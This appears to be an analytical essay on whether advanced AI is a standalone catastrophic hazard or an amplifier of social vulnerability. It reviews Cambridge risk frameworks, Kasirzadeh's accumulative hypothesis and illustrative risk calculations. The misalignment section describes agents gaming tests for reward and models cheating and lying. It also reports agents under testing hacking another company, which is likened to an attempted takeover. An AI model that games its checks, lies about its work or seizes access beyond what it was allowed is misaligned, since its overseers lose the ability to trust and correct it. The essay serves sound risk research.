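# Advanced AI as a Vulnerability Amplifier or a Standalone Hazard

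## Hazard, vulnerability and exposure in risk research

Artificial intelligence (AI) now appears on the usual lists of possible causes of global catastrophe, alongside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Researchers who agree that it belongs there disagree about how it would cause one. Some expect AI to weaken the systems people depend on, such as power grids, markets, food supply and governments, until they collapse under a shock that society would once have survived. Others expect a highly capable AI system to take control by itself, in pursuit of aims its developers never intended. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has named two positions close to these the accumulative and decisive hypotheses. The dispute matters in practice because the two views lead to different priorities, and money spent on strengthening institutions can't also fund research on safer AI systems. Much of the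 vocabulary in this debate comes from philosophy and the study of natural disasters.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk whose outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition matters in arguments about AI because it includes catastrophes that humanity survives, such as an AI system permanently taking away people's power to decide anything important. Other definitions are narrower. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for two international bodies, counts only human extinction and the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. It is unclear whether that definition covers a prosperous world under irreversible AI control, so Bostrom's broader one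 suits this subject better.

Global catastrophic risk is the wider category. It is the risk of catastrophic loss of life and well-being across the world, including from disasters from which humanity could recover. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at 10% of the world's population. Many researchers have adopted that figure as shorthand, though Sundaram and Mani acknowledge that it is arbitrary. Luke Kemp and colleagues prefer 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

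The threshold is also very high, since ten per cent of today's population is more than 800 million people. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people by the official count and perhaps 20 million on upper estimates. Even the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza pandemic, 100 million deaths, comes to 5.4% of the people then alive. Sundaram and Mani place very few events above the threshold, one of which is the Black Death. Researchers therefore have almost no past cases from which to calculate how likely such a catastrophe is or which route to it is most probable. They have to reason about mechanisms and extrapolate from smaller disasters.

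All these definitions describe an end state but not the route to it. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first appeared in 2018) accepts Bostrom's account of the outcomes that humanity should avoid, but criticises the habit of looking only for single, spectacular events that lead to them directly and quickly. Slower, more complex routes could lead to the same outcomes, and Liu, Lauta and Maas think these routes may be more likely.

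### Risk as a product of three factors

To describe those other routes, Liu and colleagues take over a formula from the study of disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external event or process that directly threatens harm, such as an asteroid or a pathogen. Vulnerability is a weakness within human social, political, economic or legal systems that makes people more likely to succumb to a hazard. Exposure is the number, scope and kind of points at which hazard and vulnerability meet.

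Their example is an earthquake. A major earthquake is a risk to a place only if the place lies in an earthquake zone and a quake of that size can destabilise its buildings or institutions. The same hazard, a strong quake, harms nobody under an empty desert, breaks windows and frightens people under a city of well-braced buildings, and can kill thousands under a city of unreinforced brick.

Because the formula multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure, the risk is zero if any one factor is zero, and halving any factor halves the risk. Liu and colleagues do not put numbers into the formula, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since vulnerability has no agreed unit. It is better read as a description of how the factors combine, which shows that people can reduce risk by acting on any of the three. A researcher who studies only hazards will overlook the other two. Nobody can prevent an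 earthquake, for example, so engineers reduce vulnerability by strengthening buildings and planners reduce exposure by keeping people off the fault line.

AI fits the formula less neatly than an earthquake does. People build it, so they could in principle reduce the hazard at its source by building it differently, later or not at all. It can also enter the formula in more than one place. Suppose an electricity company hands the running of its grid to an AI system and lets its human operators go. Any fault in that system can now directly affect the power supply, which raises exposure. The company has also lost the staff who could have run the grid by hand, which raises vulnerability. If the system pursues a harmful aim, it is also the hazard.

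Liu and colleagues make an exception to their own approach for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. Their example is a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes this region of space unfit for life. Building codes would not help, and the only defence is to address the hazard directly. Much of the argument over AI depends on whether a hostile AI belongs in this class. Liu and colleagues grant that a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human being, might well be sufficient for an existential catastrophe, but they add that nothing so powerful is necessary. They cite historical studies in which even small outside shocks destabilised societies that were already fragile.

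### A ball in a valley

The formula lists what must combine for harm to occur, but it does not describe how harm grows once it has begun. To describe that growth, researchers who study complex systems often picture a ball at the bottom of a valley. The ball's position represents the condition of a system, such as a country's banks, and a push represents a shock.

After a small push, the slopes return the ball to the bottom. This is stabilising feedback, in which a change sets off effects that reduce it, as when a thermostat switches on the heating in a cold room. Feedback can also be destabilising, so that a change leads to more of the same. In a bank run, every customer who withdraws savings gives the remaining customers a reason to withdraw theirs quickly.

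A hard enough push carries the ball over the ridge, and it then rolls into the next valley on its own. The top of the ridge is a tipping point, where a small additional change has a large effect that is hard to reverse. If the new valley is deeper than the old one, bringing the ball back takes a harder push than the one that dislodged it. The depth of the valley roughly represents resilience, which is a system's capacity to absorb a shock and reorganise while keeping its essential functions.

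The ball can therefore leave its valley if something pushes it harder, or if the valley becomes so shallow that a once harmless push is enough. The second change is easy to miss because a ball at rest looks the same in a nearly flat valley as in a deep one. Similarly, a society can go on producing its usual goods and services while its ability to recover declines.

Failures cascade when systems depend on one another. A power failure soon stops water pumps and mobile phone masts, then card payments, and hospitals begin to struggle even though they are undamaged. In March 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, ran aground in the Suez Canal and held up billions of dollars' worth of trade. Researchers call it amplification when a hazard goes on to cause far more harm than its direct impact. Cutting the connections that spread failures is rarely sensible, because they are useful most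 of the time and also let one region send help to another.

Work on volcanoes shows how much an estimate of danger can change when researchers consider what lies near a hazard as well as the hazard itself. A 2021 study by Mani and two colleagues identified several "pinch points" where volcanoes stand close to clusters of shipping lanes and submarine cables. An eruption at one of these places could have effects around the world even if it were smaller than a super-eruption. According to Sundaram and Mani, many people had assumed that only super-eruptions could cause a global catastrophe.

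The valley picture is limited because a real society is more like many balls in many connected valleys, and nobody can reliably measure how deep the valleys are. The push in the picture is also undirected, like an earthquake, whereas an intelligent opponent would search for the lowest point on the ridge.

### AI agents and misalignment

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work towards a given goal over many steps, instead of answering one question at a time. The most advanced models can already browse the internet, use digital tools, write and correct code, and plan a long series of actions, as Anadolu Agency describes in *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states*. An agent with these abilities may work for hours before a person looks at the result.

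Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise without malice, or even a malfunction in the ordinary sense. Developers train a model partly by scoring its attempts and adjusting it towards whatever scored well, but the score is only a stand-in for what they want. For example, an agent that earns a high score whenever its program passes a test can write a better program or tamper with the test. If nobody notices the tampering, training rewards both in the same way.

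In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He says that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. His main example is an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Christiano thinks the agents' behaviour followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, where takeover means that one or more AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse. He says it differed in that the agents did not treat human beings as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

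Misuse is a different problem because the AI system does what its user intends, as when a criminal gets it to write a convincing fraudulent email.

### Cambridge and the Bay Area

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies threats to human survival and ways to reduce them. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started it in 2012, according to CSER's *About us*. The university's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* credits a donation from Tallinn with setting it up. Some sources give 2011, the year Price and Tallinn met in a Copenhagen cab and talked about global catastrophe, as CSER (2021) recounted on its tenth anniversary. The centre's links with disaster research go back to its first conference on catastrophic risk, in 2016, where Liu, Lauta and Maas presented their paper.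 In 2023 it helped the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) produce *Hazards with escalation potential*, a report on hazards that would escalate into global catastrophe once they met matching vulnerabilities and exposures. Sundaram and Mani, both at CSER, wrote their review for UNDRR and the International Science Council.

The AI safety community around the San Francisco Bay Area includes university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, independent bodies such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and staff at the companies that build the most advanced models. Its members typically worry that developers will create systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to align them. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the San Francisco company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the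 next decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and CBS News reported both statements in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Christiano compares the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Both estimates are personal judgements, and they concern different outcomes, since a takeover need not kill everyone.

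The labels "Cambridge" and "Bay Area" are rough shorthand for whether a researcher tends to begin with the condition of society or with the aims and abilities of the AI system. Many people in either place take both seriously. CSER lists helping to establish the field of long-term AI safety among its achievements, and it helped organise a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter in favour of safe AI, which thousands signed. Tallinn, whose money started the Cambridge centre, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Bostrom wrote his influential early work on the dangers of superintelligence in Oxford.

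An earthquake is clearly the hazard in the risk formula, but research on advanced AI first has to settle whether AI is a hazard itself or something that increases vulnerability to other hazards.

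## How Cambridge's risk frameworks classify AI

Researchers at or close to CSER have published several frameworks for classifying the causes of global catastrophe, and three of them explicitly cover AI. All three include AI among the things that could start a catastrophe. The researchers sometimes also classify it as a source of weakness, in keeping with the centre's interest in fragile societies.

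### Critical systems, spread and failed prevention

In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and four colleagues, all at CSER, set out to compare catastrophes that begin in very different ways. They observe that most earlier research had followed a single path from one event to mass death. This worked for individual threats but could not produce a full list of them, because threats interact with the many systems people rely on. They therefore describe each scenario by a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a human failure to prevent or limit the harm.

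An asteroid strike shows how the parts fit together. People lack the technology to deflect the asteroid, so prevention fails. The impact raises a cloud of dust, which spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for so long that the food supply, a critical system, breaks down.

The Cambridge researchers define a critical system as one whose disturbance beyond some limit would sharply reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from the physical and chemical conditions for life, through cells, organs and ecosystems, to systems that depend on technology, such as food supply and health care. Each level relies on those below it. An electricity grid is less essential to individual survival than oxygen, but the technology-dependent systems keep the population at its current size and help people recover from shocks. An AI failure would most plausibly begin at this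 top level, where companies and governments install AI.

A failed harvest in one region can become a global catastrophe only if something spreads the failure. Air and water can carry dust and toxins. Failures also spread through human networks and through anything that copies itself, such as a virus, a computer worm or an ideology. They spread fastest when these combine, as when an infectious organism travels on a worldwide network of flights. Avin and colleagues also give the example of a cyber attack that moves between critical systems at the speed of digital communication, shutting down health and security systems and disrupting mines and power plants. They don't mention AI there, but an AI system able to write and adapt its own attack software could spread in the same way.

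AI appears as "weaponised artificial intelligence" in a table of eight scenarios that could each start a catastrophe. The other seven are an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption, a natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, and the sudden end of a geoengineering programme that had been cooling the planet. For each scenario, the table shows which critical systems it would probably undermine and how the damage would spread.

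The table includes the use of advanced AI as a weapon but not accidents in advanced AI, though the authors mention both elsewhere in the paper. It also has no entry for an AI system that seeks control for its own ends. The authors say that their list is far from comprehensive, so this omission doesn't show that they thought such a system impossible.

A second table matches critical systems with six remedies. The one closest to AI is "digital resilience", which means keeping critical digital systems working despite errors or attacks. Another is restricting the spread of risky technologies. None of the six concerns how developers train AI or what goals an AI system pursues.

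The framework classifies risks this way to help find remedies that work against several of them. Asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help against all three. Digital resilience is similarly useful, since a power company that can run its grid without its usual software is better off whether a criminal, a bug or an AI system has disabled that software. Avin and colleagues caution that working against several risks does not automatically make a remedy a priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter.

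Their treatment of failed prevention could be the part most useful for classifying AI, though they hardly apply it to AI. They point to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also promoted it. They also note that "a pandemic" covers very different cases. One might start because governments spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because a laboratory accidentally released a pathogen. Weaponised AI could be divided in the same way. Criminals who steal a powerful model exploit a developer's poor security, whereas a government that builds the same model into its weapons has made a deliberate choice, and a remedy for one would do little about the other.

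### Omission, negligence and intention

Liu and colleagues, who were not CSER staff, concentrate on how weaknesses come to exist. All three take a legal and policy approach, and they sort vulnerabilities largely by the kind of human conduct behind them:

- Ontological vulnerability comes from existing at all. People need food, water and air almost without interruption, and no law can change that.
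- Passive vulnerability comes from omission. The technology for a defence against asteroids may exist, for example, but nobody has deployed it.
- Active vulnerability comes from negligence, when people do act but without enough care. Farmers around the world plant the same few crop varieties, and a single engineered disease could then destroy much of the harvest.
- Intended vulnerability is a weakness that somebody creates or keeps on purpose. An intelligence service may find a flaw in the software that runs power stations and leave it in place, hoping to use it against a rival.

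Misaligned AI appears in the last group, which is a strange place for it because misalignment is by definition a mismatch with what people intend. The best defence of the label is a comparison with another example in the group. Some nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch as soon as a warning arrives, even though warning systems can give false alarms. They accept a higher chance of accidental war because they think readiness deters an attack. A company that releases an AI system it cannot fully align, to stay ahead of its competitors, is making a similar trade-off. But the company wants the lead and only tolerates the misalignment, which sounds more like negligence.

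A second difficulty is that a vulnerability in this framework is a weakness inside human systems, while an AI system that acts against people looks much more like a hazard, the outside source of danger. The framework also lists AI, with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, among the technologies that pose existential hazards. Its classification of exposure includes AI as well, beside nuclear power, because society develops such technologies for other purposes and in doing so exposes itself to new dangers.

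AI therefore occupies all three positions in the formula of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Some of this is loose classification, but the AI-run power grid described earlier does fit all three. The classification lacks a way to specify which AI system, in which use, belongs in which position.

The authors are clearer when they describe what AI might do. They think research on aligning a superintelligence is worthwhile, but they also want attention for "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. Their example is AI-enhanced surveillance, which combines automatic hacking, location tracking, drones and large-scale data analysis. It could help the police stop a group engineering a pandemic, or help a totalitarian government find and repress its opponents. It could also reveal nuclear weapons that a country had considered safely hidden, giving that country more reason to use them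 early for fear of losing them in a first strike.

They also describe a slower route to catastrophe. AI may cause unemployment, automated cyber attacks and a flood of computer-generated propaganda. None of these is a global catastrophe, but together they could make people deeply anxious about technology and distrustful of those who regulate it. Governments might then pass rushed laws that do more harm than good and find it harder to cooperate with one another. This would leave them less able to respond to an engineered pathogen or severe climate change, even if AI caused neither.

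The effects that Liu and colleagues present together act on different parts of the risk formula. Revealing hidden nuclear weapons makes a war more likely, so it raises the probability of a hazard. Damaging cooperation increases vulnerability, because it makes an outbreak of a new pathogen worse without changing the probability that the pathogen appears. In later work on the first kind of effect, Liu's co-author Maas (2023) describes how military uses of AI create new points at which equipment can fail or operators can make mistakes, and how they may also change how rival states judge the stability of the balance between them. Either could push a crisis towards escalation.

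Near its end, the paper considers whether a catastrophe needs a spectacular hazard. It rewrites its formula to combine an ordinary hazard with an existential vulnerability, which means that society has become fragile enough for a minor event to bring it down. The formula still includes a hazard because a vulnerability does not cause a catastrophe until something triggers it. If AI only makes society more fragile, the total danger still depends on how often something else goes wrong.

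### A hazard that society produces

The most recent and most careful of the three frameworks comes from *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025). Nine of the paper's twelve authors were at CSER. It treats the world's economic, social, political and cultural relations, and the materials people extract and move, as one connected "global system", and examines how risk arises within it.

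The framework classifies climate change, nuclear weapons and advanced AI as hazards that emerge within this system, unlike an asteroid, which would reach it from outside. It also explains the AI hazard in social terms. A handful of companies lead the race to develop AI, and economic and geopolitical competition drives them forward despite widespread concern about the consequences. Governments have not removed the incentives to create such hazards, and a company can benefit greatly from behaviour that is collectively harmful.

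This weakens the contrast between the two views of AI. Someone could believe that the main danger is a single misaligned system and still think that markets, rivalry between states and weak regulation are why anyone would build it. Addressing those causes would then reduce the hazard at its source rather than help society survive it.

This framework has no separate category for exposure. The authors explain that exposure is a useful concept for earthquakes, which are local, but is hard to separate from vulnerability when the catastrophe is global. For example, air travel can turn a local epidemic into a pandemic, which could be described as a weakness of the world or as a way of exposing more people. They count it under vulnerability. They also think the global system plays a part in almost all global catastrophic risk, with exceptions such as exotic physical events like the collapse of the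 vacuum. Liu and colleagues had likewise set aside hazards too large for resilience to matter.

The framework's main addition is to treat amplification separately. Vulnerability is a property a system has before a hazard strikes, whereas amplification is a process that starts afterwards. People can contribute to it while trying to protect themselves. For example, when food prices jump, some governments restrict exports, which usually pushes prices up further.

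Arnscheidt and colleagues discuss AI's place in amplification in a single sentence, which is easy to misread. They write that developments in AI capabilities could be amplified into catastrophe well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. This could happen if AI destabilises societies and economies, or if it interacts with biological and nuclear risks. In the first case, AI causes the initial disturbance and the global system amplifies it, which is nearly the reverse of the idea that AI amplifies society's problems.

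### Connection, uniformity and dependence

The same authors' discussion of vulnerability gives more support to the idea that AI makes society weaker. They describe three long-term trends that they think have made the world more fragile, although each has also brought large benefits.

The world has become more connected. The number of airline passengers rose from 2 billion to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019, and the international food trade has grown substantially in recent decades. Connections protect against small shocks but let large failures spread. In one thought experiment, a hundred ladders lean against a wall and someone ties them together. Each ladder is now much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

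Food production has also become more uniform, as a few species of grain, a few companies and a few countries account for a growing share of it. This raises output in normal times but leaves fewer ways to adapt when conditions change suddenly.

The last trend is dependence on advanced technology and the complicated organisations that make and run it. No individual fully understands either. New crop varieties, fertiliser and machinery greatly increased harvests during the twentieth century, and most people now depend on those technologies to survive. Dependence and connection can also reinforce each other, as when a shortage of computer chips on the other side of the world left the United States short of new cars. Returning to older methods is often difficult because people lose the infrastructure and knowledge those methods required.

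The authors mention AI only once in this part of the paper, when they say they expect its growing use in agriculture to deepen the dependence on technology. They don't explain how, but suppose farmers let AI systems decide when to sow, irrigate and spray, and after twenty years few of them remember how to do it alone. Harvests may be better every year, but if the systems stop working during a drought, the losses will be worse than before anyone adopted AI. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the term latent risk for this kind of danger, which present-day activity creates but which becomes active only under certain future conditions.

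The mechanism is plausible, but one sentence about farming can't establish how large the effect is. The effect might even be negative for a long time, since better forecasts and more efficient irrigation would also protect farmers from ordinary droughts. The paper allows for this in general terms, saying that technology and uniformity probably help the world absorb some smaller shocks.

### What "vulnerability amplifier" means

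All three Cambridge frameworks treat AI as more than a vulnerability amplifier. Avin and colleagues list it as a scenario alongside asteroids and nuclear war. Liu and colleagues place it under vulnerability, exposure and hazard, and Arnscheidt and colleagues call it a hazard that can also deepen dependence.

The phrase "vulnerability amplifier" is also ambiguous, because it joins a property (vulnerability) and a process (amplification) that the 2025 paper keeps apart. In the farming example, farmers who have forgotten how to work without AI are more vulnerable before any drought begins. If a drought then begins, and AI purchasing systems in every rich country react to the first price rise by hoarding grain until poor countries can't afford any, AI is part of the amplification. A government could address the forgotten skills years in advance with training and spare equipment, but it would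 need to interrupt the hoarding within days. People who use the phrase usually seem to mean only that AI increases vulnerability.

A more radical objection is that researchers should stop asking whether AI is a hazard or a contributing factor. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter in a CSER anthology, criticises leading texts for treating AI as a single, uniform group of hazards when its dangers could take many forms. It partly targets the philosopher Toby Ord, who separates direct existential risks from "risk factors" that make such risks worse, and prioritises the direct risks. The chapter argues that a risk often counts as direct because somebody can tell a story about how it would kill everyone, and that the story for AI is far from complete. It proposes asking instead how much a given process raises the overall likelihood of extinction in a world with particular weaknesses, and by what plausible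 routes.

That question is better because it puts every kind of contribution on the same scale. But the old labels are still useful, because two processes may add equally to the overall risk and yet need quite different remedies, as a simple calculation shows.

### A calculation with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented to show how the two kinds of contribution compare. They are not estimates of how dangerous the world is.

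The table shows four hypothetical hazards unrelated to AI. Each has some probability of striking during the next century and, if it strikes, some probability of causing global collapse. The second probability represents the world's vulnerability to that hazard. Arnscheidt and colleagues define collapse roughly as a rapid change after which the global system can no longer provide most people with the means to live. The last two columns assume that AI has raised each vulnerability by half.

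| Hazard | Chance of striking | Chance of then causing collapse | Risk of collapse | Chance of causing collapse, with AI | Risk of collapse, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 15% | 1.5% |
| C | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| D | 5% | 20% | 1.0% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Total | | | about 3% | | about 4.5% |

Simple addition slightly overstates the totals, because two hazards could both lead to collapse in the same century. If the hazards were independent, the exact figures would be 2.97% and 4.43%.

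AI has added 1.5 percentage points to the total chance of collapse without causing any catastrophe by itself. A standalone AI hazard with a 1.5% chance of causing collapse would have added the same amount, so anyone who looked only at the total could not tell the two cases apart.

The two cases would respond differently to the same policy, though. Suppose governments halve every vulnerability. If AI increases vulnerability, the total risk falls from 4.5% to 2.25%. If AI is a standalone hazard, the risk from the other four falls from 3% to 1.5%, but the AI risk stays at 1.5% if resilience gives no protection against it, so the total is 3%. Research that made takeover impossible would remove 1.5 points in the standalone case and have no effect in the other.

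The comparison changes when the standalone risk is larger. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI takeover this century at 10%. To add as much through vulnerability alone, AI would have to raise the total from 3% to 13%:

(3% + 10%) ÷ 3% ≈ 4.3

AI would have to make the world about 4.3 times as vulnerable to every hazard, raising the chance that Hazard D causes collapse when it strikes from 20% to about 87%. That is a very large increase for a technology that also has useful effects. Even if every hazard were certain to cause collapse, the total chance of collapse could not exceed 30%, the sum of the chances that the hazards strike. AI could therefore add at most 27 percentage points through vulnerability, so with these numbers that effect could never match a takeover risk above 27%.

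The result depends entirely on the invented 3% and the assumed 10%, so it doesn't establish that takeover is the greater danger. If takeover instead has a 1% chance, a rise in vulnerability of only a third does as much harm. The example does show that people who consider AI mainly a source of vulnerability must assume either that the world is already fairly dangerous or that AI makes it much more vulnerable.

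The calculation also treats the factors as independent when they are not. AI may make some hazards more likely as well as making society weaker, as in the nuclear examples. If it raised both the chance of each hazard and each vulnerability by half, the total would be 6.75%, because the two increases multiply. The calculation leaves out the ways hazards affect one another. A war can cause a famine, and a famine can make an epidemic worse. Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues list AI among several drivers of global catastrophic risk that can interact in this way but that researchers usually study separately.

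Nobody has measured these quantities, and Liu and colleagues say in a note that their formula isn't a mathematically valid equation. *Democratising Risk* warns that putting numbers on personal judgements can create a false sense of certainty. The direction of the effect is also open to dispute, since AI that detected outbreaks early or kept power grids stable could make society less vulnerable. If it reduced every vulnerability in the example by a third, the total would fall to 2%.

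Arnscheidt and colleagues think it is unclear whether humanity could recover from a global collapse, whereas a takeover, as defined here, is irreversible. A percentage point of takeover risk may therefore be worse than a percentage point of collapse risk.

Finally, in the example, AI raises vulnerability by half in a single step. Any real increase would build up over years from many separate harms, and institutions would repair some of them before the next one arrived.

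## The case that many smaller AI harms could end in collapse

Separate harms add up only if they arrive faster than people can repair them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI disruptions reduce a society's resilience by 5 points a year on a 100-point scale, and that its institutions repair a fifth of the accumulated loss each year. The loss stops growing at 25 points, because a fifth of 25 is 5. With the same yearly damage, the loss levels off at 50 points if institutions repair only a tenth each year, and approaches 100, with no resilience left, if they repair only a twentieth. Anyone who argues that small AI harms could end in collapse therefore has to explain why repairs would not keep up.

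Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument.

### Two hypotheses about AI catastrophe

Kasirzadeh objects that researchers study AI's social risks, such as misinformation, discrimination, surveillance and job losses, separately from existential risk, and that few ask whether the social risks could lead to it. Her example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google to speak about its dangers. He told CNN in 2023 that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

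She calls the conventional view the decisive hypothesis. It holds that the existential risk from superintelligence is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is an AI system that seizes the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. The accumulative hypothesis holds that less severe disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

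The decisive pathway starts with a single misaligned superintelligence, while the accumulative pathway starts with local disturbances caused by many AI systems, as when a trading program unsettles a market or a recommendation system spreads false news.

A superintelligence with access to factories, energy grids and communications could reach every part of society it needed to, whereas ordinary AI systems each affect a limited cluster of activities. Wider damage from ordinary systems therefore has to spread between clusters through particular connections.

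Finally, the catastrophes develop differently. A superintelligence that acquires more computing power becomes more capable, which helps it acquire still more, and Kasirzadeh sees nothing in the process that would hold it back. She draws the accumulative path as a zigzag, because society partly recovers after each disruption but becomes more fragile over time. Each new disruption also becomes more likely to reinforce existing problems.

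These differences don't have to occur together. A group of misaligned AI systems could take control slowly over many years, and a single faulty program could bring down a fragile market in an afternoon. Both of her pathways also end suddenly, but in the accumulative case, years of visible damage come first, during which people could act.

### From a local fault to a changed system

To explain how small disturbances grow, Kasirzadeh turns to systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. She describes four stages:

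- Perturbation is the initial disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model.
- Propagation carries its effects elsewhere, as when a small trading error sets off automated responses from other traders' programs.
- Compounding makes the effects larger. AI systems may build on one another's mistakes, or destabilising feedback may set in.
- Catastrophic transition happens when the system passes a tipping point, like glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

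An invented example shows how the stages could follow one another. An AI model that many banks use begins to overestimate the risk of lending to farms in one region. The banks cut their lending and some farms fail. Those failures enter the model's data and appear to confirm its estimate, so the banks cut lending again. Eventually so many farms close that the local suppliers and mills leave, and farming doesn't return even after somebody corrects the model.

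She applies this to three subsystems of the world. In the economy, AI could replace routine office work while most of the gains go to people who already have the means to adapt. In politics, governments could use AI to watch their citizens, whose resistance would give governments a reason to watch them more closely. In the military, AI changes the balance of power and the kinds of technology states fund. The subsystems affect one another. For example, rivalry between states can lead governments to fund AI they would otherwise regulate.

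The stages organise a scenario and show that small AI harms could grow into a catastrophe. But most faults in markets and power grids never get past propagation, because somebody notices and fixes them. How often the later stages follow is an empirical question.

### The MISTER scenario

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment called MISTER, which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in a 2040 in which AI agents manage much of industry and many homes, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet.

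The first harm is manipulation. AI assistants learn how each person responds and adjust their persuasion to suit, and fabricated videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. People can no longer trust messages that seem to come from friends. Security worsens as criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens.

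Democracies as well as dictatorships have adopted mass surveillance. People who think somebody may be watching keep their opinions to themselves, and AI systems single out some groups for unfair scrutiny.

The economy is also in trouble. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead separate blocs with their own technology and financial systems, and smaller countries have to choose between them.

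Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts disrupt essential services for billions of people, financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and AI systems in health care and communications begin to fail in the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and society may never recover.

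The paper offers much more support for some steps than for others.

| Step in the scenario | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Surveillance makes people censor themselves | Legal research and a study in Uganda and Zimbabwe |
| Democracies spy on their critics | Cases in Greece and Poland |
| AI makes it easier to design deadly substances | An experiment on compounds resembling the nerve agent VX |
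| One fault spreads through a market or a power grid | Research on automated trading and past blackouts |
| AI eliminates 40% of jobs | Economists' varying views on AI and work, but no source for the figure |
| One attack blacks out parts of three continents | None |
| Blackouts lead to riots and then to wider wars | Only the general point that subsystems affect one another |
| Society can't recover | The argument that today's world is more interconnected than any past civilisation |

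Most of the steps supported by evidence describe the slow erosion, while the steps that turn it into a catastrophe are largely narrative. Some of the evidence is also thin. Kasirzadeh says the study in Uganda and Zimbabwe found that self-censorship correlates directly with AI surveillance, but the study is qualitative, according to its title. Qualitative research can show why people say they keep quiet, but it is poorly suited to measuring how closely self-censorship and surveillance are related.

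She argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a world that AI has already weakened, but her example is simultaneous attacks on the power grids of three continents. That would be a disaster for any society that runs on electricity, so readers can't tell how much of the collapse comes from the attacks and how much from the years of erosion before them. Better sources wouldn't solve this problem, and a thought experiment doesn't need a source for every step anyway, since its purpose is to show how something could happen. A clearer test would compare the same attacks in two versions of 2040, one with healthy institutions and one without, or replace them with something ordinary such as a bad harvest.

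The erosion may also have made the attack possible, because the attackers built their network from insecure household devices. If so, AI has increased the hazard as well as the vulnerability, and securing those devices might do more good than restoring public trust.

Kasirzadeh is also vague about how the final crisis would threaten humanity as a whole. It doesn't involve nuclear weapons, the engineered pathogens from the build-up, or food, which Avin and colleagues treat as a critical system.

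Any long scenario is also less likely than it sounds. If six steps each had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 1.6% chance of happening. This is a good reason not to read MISTER as a forecast, but it is a weaker objection to the accumulative hypothesis, because many other sequences could lead from erosion to collapse.

### Near-term AI as a risk factor

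Two years earlier, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made a more cautious argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They treat AI as what Toby Ord calls a risk factor, something that makes other existential risks worse, and consider only AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to deploying. In 2022 that mainly meant systems such as social media feeds, facial recognition and automated cyber defence.

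Most of their pathways end at a familiar danger, so they are clearer than MISTER about what would cause the final harm. For example, social media companies use AI to keep people's attention, and material that makes people angry tends to hold it. False claims spread, people become more polarised, and fewer of them trust the authorities. AI has then made society more vulnerable to a deadly virus. If one appears, fewer people accept quarantine, masks or vaccines, and more die.

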